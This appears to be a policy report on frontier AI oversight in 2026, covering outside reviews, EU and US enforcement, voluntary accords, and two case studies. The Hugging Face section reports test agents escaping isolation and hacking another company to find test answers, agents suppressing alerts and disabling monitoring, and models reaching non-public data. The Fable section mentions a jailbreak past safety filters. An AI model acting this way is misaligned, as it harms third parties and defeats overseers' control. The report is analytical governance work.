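Outside review can make poor decisions of this kind harder to defend. Since April 2026 Anthropic's trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers must keep trade secrets confidential, but they can publish their disagreements with the report and any concerns about how Anthropic treated them.

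Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if its report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, so the obligation may now depend mainly on how much it removes from its next report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the company has acted, though Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

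About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. It does not assess whether the decisions were good, and a company could hold every required meeting and record every objection but still release a dangerous model.

The part of a company that is legally responsible for compliance can be different from the part that decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives European regulators a company inside the EU to hold responsible. It is less clear that the Irish directors could stop a release, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework.

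### When employees object

Two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Executives had replied to the warnings that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security measures, the employees told the New York Times. DT Next republished the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

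The newspaper saw the messages, so its account is stronger than one based on later recollection, but the messages do not prove that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but that it needs to move faster. The case shows the limit of such channels, because the warning reached people who could act on it and they put the schedule first.

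In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Three months earlier, OpenAI's governance framework had listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the framework. Spreading the team's work across other groups could bring safety staff closer to the engineers who build the models, but it also makes it harder to say who has failed if nobody notices a danger.

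Employees whose concerns go unanswered inside a company may need legal protection to report them elsewhere. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

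These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a problem might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the people staff can report to, so it would not have protected the two OpenAI employees for speaking to the New York Times.

In the EU, people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations to the AI Office through a confidential online tool. The office runs a separate channel for companies that build products on another company's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those companies may notice dangerous behaviour before a regulator does, but they depend on the provider they would be reporting.

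Anthropic promises not to use contracts that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It must also tell its board every quarter about reports that someone has broken its policy, including reports it could not substantiate. This would help directors notice a pattern among complaints that managers had dismissed individually.

### What the AI Office can compel

The European Commission gained the strongest formal powers over frontier AI companies on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the AI Office can increase the pressure on a company:

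1. **Demand documents.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require technical documentation, reports on a model and other evidence that the company has followed the rules.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts if the documents are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can require access to the model and its source code.
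3. **Order changes.** Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply or to reduce a serious risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. **Impose a fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office can start a formal dialogue with the company before it demands access or orders changes. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This could produce a safer model much sooner than a long legal dispute would. But the office might accept a vague promise, which would be no easier to enforce than a vague safety framework.

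An order to withdraw a model could cost a company far more than a fine. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $50 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU from products built on one model. Losing that market could cost it up to $10 billion a year in revenue. A recall would have less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. It had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

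Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argues that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use penalties where appropriate. But European officials also have to consider retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

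### How American penalties compare

In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can be up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

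The table applies these limits to a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
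| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1.5 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 3% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Time the company takes to earn it | About 11 days | About 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |

The European figure is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is far above the fixed amount of €15 million. The fixed amount matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than €15 million. It prevents a start-up with a powerful model and little income from facing a trivial fine.

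SB 53 sets no overall limit on penalties, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Ten violations could cost up to $10 million in California and up to $28 million in New York, with $1 million for the first and $27 million for the other nine. California would need to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the European maximum.

A state penalty on this scale is unlikely to change a decision about a model worth billions of dollars. A lawsuit could still matter because it can expose internal messages, damage a company's reputation and help other people bring claims. The European fine is large enough to affect the decision if executives believe the Commission might impose it.

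Under Illinois's SB 315, a yearly independent audit could reveal a violation without an employee's complaint or a public incident. The attorneys general of California and New York will depend more on company reports, whistleblowers and the press.

State enforcement also faces federal opposition. In January 2026 the Department of Justice created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Even an unsuccessful challenge could delay an enforcement case and take up state lawyers' time.

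### The enforcement record so far

By early December 2026, no fine against a frontier developer under the EU's rules for general-purpose models had become public. This is weak evidence about the AI Office's determination, because the office had held its powers for only four months. Christoph compares the situation with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several platforms soon after those rules began to apply, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information.

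Of the three states, only California had its law in force during 2026. California has sued OpenAI, and the next section covers that case along with the events at Hugging Face.

The federal government took the most forceful American action, using powers that Congress did not design for assessing AI models. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. So the United States can stop a release even though its review process is officially voluntary.

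The review is less voluntary if a company worries that the government will use export controls against it for declining. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, criticises the unpublished review framework as licensing in practice. A licensing law would at least set out the standard a model must meet and how a company could appeal.

### Who checks the assessors

An assessor can miss a danger, which puts the public at risk, or raise a false alarm, which may delay a useful product or harm a careful company's reputation. The consequences for the assessor depend mostly on who chose it and who pays it.

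| Assessor | Who chooses and funds it | What can follow from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent index | The organisation that publishes it, often with donors' money | Public criticism and a correction in a later edition |
| Government tester | Government, with public money | Questions from legislators, a change of leadership or a smaller budget |
| Paid auditor | Usually the company under assessment | Loss of reputation or clients, and possibly a legal claim by the client |

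An index has no power to stop a release, so its mistakes do limited direct harm. Readers can compare its grades with the published evidence, and other organisations can produce rival rankings. But the AI Safety Index keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which reviewer made a poor judgement. An index that is too generous may also face less pressure than one that is too harsh, since companies have little reason to complain about undeservedly high grades.

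Government testers answer to elected politicians. A parliamentary committee can question the head of UK AISI in public, as one did after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. However, the institute takes no responsibility for release decisions, and the company doesn't promise to follow its advice. If a model passes the institute's tests and later causes a disaster, the public may have no one to blame, because the institute could truthfully say that it never called the model safe, and the company could truthfully say that government scientists tested it.

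Secrecy weakens this political check in the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research institute, called the decision to withhold the federal review framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Even if the tests must stay secret, the government could publish rules on conflicts of interest and on how a company can challenge a result. Doubts about CAISSI's independence make such rules more important.

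European law has a clearer route for challenging a regulator. A company can challenge a fine under the AI Act at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The court protects companies from excessive fines, but it offers less help if the AI Office misses a danger or decides not to act.

A paid auditor has the most obvious conflict of interest, because a company may prefer one that finds few problems. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and discipline those that did poor work. AI auditors have no equivalent board and no settled standard for judging whether an audit was careless.

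Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem by ruling out reviewers whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a sensible test, but few organisations have both the skill to assess a frontier model and enough other work not to need the companies' goodwill. Paying auditors from a common fund, with a public body assigning them to companies, would reduce the conflict of interest. The companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets, so the public body would need strict security rules.

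### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Outside auditors are also part of the main American agreement on AI safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document creates no new legal requirements, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding".

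The signatories promised four layers of control, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
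2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth promise could change how companies make decisions, because executives cannot easily hide a finding if the auditor reports directly to independent directors. But the accord doesn't require the committee to approve a release. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, so the public and the government might not learn of a serious weakness that the directors know about.

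Trump then announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord, and that the White House later gave the date as 3 December.

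| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since journalists can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the order is awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for auditors to use are due. An auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped design.

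Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor and the accord does not set a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore announce successful audits even if one auditor spent months examining training records and the other a week reading policies. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which may reduce these differences.

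A company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor faces no penalty under the accord. It might still face legal trouble if it misled investors or customers about what it had done. That possibility encourages companies to describe their work accurately, but also to promise little.

A similar voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed in Europe on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call involves more governments than the White House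 Accord but is less specific about what a company must set up.

### Is self-regulation enough?

Supporters of self-regulation can point to its speed. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes 93 days after the signing and a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. The companies also know their own systems better than legislators do and can change a control as soon as a new danger appears. A law requiring a particular test might force them to keep running it long after every model could pass.

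The accord also covers companies that are not part of other agreements. Meta has not signed the European Code of Practice, but it has now promised an outside audit and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that several layers of audit should give people more confidence in what the laboratories build.

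Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start". His company's own policy gives a strong reason not to rely on such agreements for long. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, decided which of them had to show that their systems were safe, and judged whether the developers' arguments were good enough. It sees voluntary review as a shorter-term measure.

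Earlier promises give some support to both sides. Most of the companies that first signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but the rest faced no penalty. Companies also found it easiest to keep the promises that required a document. OpenAI already had a framework, an advisory group and a board committee when its executives put a release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings.

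The case against self-regulation is therefore strongest when safety measures would slow a company down or reduce its market share. Voluntary controls can work well for problems a company already wants to fix, such as a flaw that could let thieves steal its model, but they are weaker when a delay would mainly protect outsiders and help a competitor. A penalty changes that incentive, and so does a regulator who can order every company to meet the same standard.

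The accord allows for such a change, as its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could begin with the promises the companies have already made. A short law could require each company to name its auditor, publish the terms of the audit and report any serious finding not fixed within a set period. The law would add little work for companies that were keeping their promises, and a regulator could enforce its specific requirements against the others.

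## How did the frameworks work in two cases of 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. The same four questions apply to both cases. Did the frameworks cover the risk? Did an assessment apply at that stage? Who had the evidence? Who was accountable for the outcome?

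### Anthropic's tests before release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company expected people to find some jailbreaks, and aimed to keep them narrow or expensive and to detect attacks quickly.

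Anthropic also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoyed users, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the filters would usually reach only harmless material. The main point of dispute became whether the weakness that alarmed the government lay inside this margin.

### Ninety minutes to comply

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*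 (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, press accounts described a method that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic saw only minor, already known flaws in the demonstration it reviewed.

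Ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had announced a voluntary review of up to 30 days, far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had. That review takes place before release, though, and a weakness in a public model may need a faster response. But Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the specific security concern, so the company could not use the 90 minutes to fix it.

The review process was not yet running when the Commerce Department acted. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the department had only a consultative role in designing the process. Before the order, the government may have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted such requests.

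### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The department often sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Separate regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

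Both grounds were new for an AI model. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power.

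Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of going to court.

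### Further testing and the return of the models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. At least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers from using this technique, because they could get the same help from other models. However, the tests covered only the examples in the report, so they could not rule out that a variation of the technique would give access to more dangerous abilities.

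The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the public has only the company's account of this because officials told the centre that month to stop publishing its assessments.

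On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing.

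The effects reached beyond Anthropic. HSF Kramer cites reports that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first.

### The four questions in the Fable case

Hacking was clearly in scope, since Anthropic had built safeguards against it and the executive order was largely about it. But the two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, no company could release a new model.

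Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. The government might have scored it higher, but a shared scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed.

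Government testers examined Fable's safeguards as part of a thorough assessment before release. Assessment after release was improvised, as no established procedure determined who should check a new finding or how long Fable's developer had to respond. An American company took its concerns to senior officials, and the department issued an order.

Access to the evidence was also uneven. Officials had the Amazon report, but Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to work out which report had probably prompted the order. At the time, the public saw neither the order nor the government's reasons for it.

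The order immediately harmed Anthropic and its customers, whether or not it was justified. The department did not have to defend its decision in public, although Legion's lawsuit could force it to do so in court. Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military use. The administration's allies denied this. Published reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

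### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to a test they were trying to pass.

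About 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions during the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the state's complaint. That is an average of almost five actions a minute. People could not have reviewed each one as it happened, so OpenAI needed automatic monitoring that could stop the agents.

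OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

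OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### The disclosures that followed

The Hugging Face attack followed a similar incident in June, when OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, a company may undercount its own incidents.

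Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta both said that their AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. An Anthropic model also reached paywalled vote-count data from the state of Georgia, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four advocacy groups filed this separate lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The groups cite reports that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and other losses of control.

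Such totals are hard to compare. One company might count only successful break-ins, while another also counts failed attempts and harmless visits to websites. A company that searches its records more carefully will also find more incidents.

### California's case against OpenAI

A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, soon after the company disclosed the breach, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure.

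The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its title page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
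- **The law on public nuisance** covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

OpenAI's voluntary promises matter under the first law. Bonta alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI told the public about a safeguard it did not use, the state can argue that this was deceptive, even if no law required the safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported a related complaint from February, in which the watchdog group the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

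The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave this figure to the attorney general's office, but had publicly disclosed a lower one. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents reported by OpenAI, not confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell how many were serious without details of each incident, which California says OpenAI refused to provide. According to the state, the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

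The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order could matter more than either, because it could force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

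OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

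Pusateri is right that other companies have had such incidents, and Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But incidents at other companies do not rebut the narrower claim that OpenAI described its monitoring inaccurately. The state still has to prove that claim, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" will depend partly on what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand.

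### The four questions in the Hugging Face case

The breach involved two risks that the European Code requires companies to assess, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's framework also covers hacking. California's SB 53 covers both risks in principle, but it probably did not require a report of this breach, which caused no known death or injury. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before.

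Timing was a bigger problem than scope, because the attack took place during testing, before most legal duties apply. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards from models during experiments. Testers sometimes need to do this to measure a model's full ability, but then only the test environment and monitoring are left to contain the model. In this case, the environment failed and the monitoring did not catch the failure in time.

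OpenAI had most of the evidence in its own records, but the victim, Hugging Face, discovered the attack first. Later investigators depended on what OpenAI chose to give them or what a subpoena could obtain. Hugging Face published its own interim technical report, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. When a victim doesn't notice an attack, there may be no second account.

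By early December nobody had paid a penalty for the breach, either through California's lawsuit or under the EU's rules. The European Commission could not fine frontier developers until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Soares reports that a European association of small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and criticised Europe's silence about the attack.

### OpenAI's first place for risk assessment

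The July 2026 AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the reviewers could not have taken it into account.

The ranking and the breach are also compatible, because the index's risk assessment domain largely covers how companies test their models, not how securely they contain them. OpenAI had correctly identified that its models were good at hacking, but then failed to contain them. Its first place did not mean that it tested its models safely.

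The case still shows a weakness in grading from public evidence. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack and before the institute's deadline, but the reviewers could not see those private messages. An indicator for how securely a company runs its tests would help only if the company let someone check.

OpenAI's first place meant only that reviewers preferred its practices to those of eight other companies. The breach also doesn't prove that another company deserved first place, since Anthropic and Meta had incidents too.

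### The two cases side by side

The government acted faster in the case with no known victim, partly because export controls can restrict access to a released model but would not have stopped agents from escaping a test inside an American company.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Researchers got past some of Fable 5's filters; no known harm | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company |
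| Was the risk in scope? | Yes, but there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak | Yes for OpenAI's framework and the European Code; SB 53 probably required no incident report |
| Did an assessment apply at that stage? | Yes before release; no set procedure for a weakness found afterwards | Few legal duties applied during testing, and OpenAI's monitoring failed |
| Who had the evidence? | Amazon and the government first, then Anthropic; the public had mainly Anthropic's account | OpenAI had most of the records, but Hugging Face discovered the attack |
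| Who acted, and how soon? | The Commerce Department, three days after release | California sued almost four months after the disclosure |
| Who answered for the outcome? | Anthropic lost the use of both models, and a customer sued the government | OpenAI faces a lawsuit, with no ruling by early December |
| What changed? | A new filter and promises of earlier government access | Promises of stronger monitoring and more isolated test environments |

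## Does combining them close the gaps?

Combining assessments can close a gap when one has something another lacks. A regulator can fine a company that breaks its own framework, and a government tester can examine a model that independent graders never see. Combining assessments helps much less when they all share the same weakness.

### Three ways to combine assessments

Several assessors can check the same model separately. The company tests it, UK AISI tests it again, and a nonprofit such as Apollo Research looks for deception. Some outsiders use a different method to test a company's safety conclusions, while others supply expertise or staff the company needs (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Both are useful, but extra staff who follow the company's own method do not provide a second opinion.

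One instrument can also build on another. California's law enforces a company's own framework, and the AI Safety Index grades it. This gives a voluntary document more force, but its weaknesses carry over to the instruments that rely on it. For example, if the framework sets a threshold too high, even a careful audit of compliance can't correct it.

Finally, each company can adopt the best practices its competitors have already put in writing. This requires no new institution, and SaferAI has estimated how much it could achieve.

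### The best of every framework

Stelling and colleagues imagined a framework that matched the highest score any of the twelve companies received on each of 65 criteria. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18% and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic's, the highest-scoring real framework.

| Area | Median company | Best of all companies | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
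| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

Companies have the most to learn from one another about governance. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. G42 scored 90% for both a risk committee of senior managers and yearly external audits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five companies the study treats as leading developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. However, companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

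Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist in banking, aviation and nuclear power, so AI companies mainly need to adopt them. But better risk analysis may need methods that nobody has developed yet. Copying competitors can't fix a weakness that every company shares, such as failing to look for unknown risks.

Companies can also drop their best practices. Between February and August 2025, xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but a later version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". A regulator could prevent this by making the best existing practice a legal minimum. But companies might stop volunteering new promises if each one could become a permanent duty for the whole industry.

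### How shared evidence weakens independent checks

Suppose that three assessors examine a dangerous model and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that half of each assessor's misses have one common cause, such as a misleading company document that all three rely on. This common cause makes all of them miss the danger 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, each assessor must miss it often enough to bring its total to 30%:

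0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176

If these remaining misses are independent, the chance that all three assessors miss the danger is:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³ ≈ 0.155, or 15.5%

This is almost six times the earlier figure, even though each assessor is as good as before. The numbers are hypothetical.

Adding a fourth assessor with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 15.1%, and no number of extra assessors could bring it below 15%. If the original three instead cut the common cause's share of their misses to a quarter, the figure would fall to about 8.8%. Finding a different source of evidence can therefore help more than adding another assessor.

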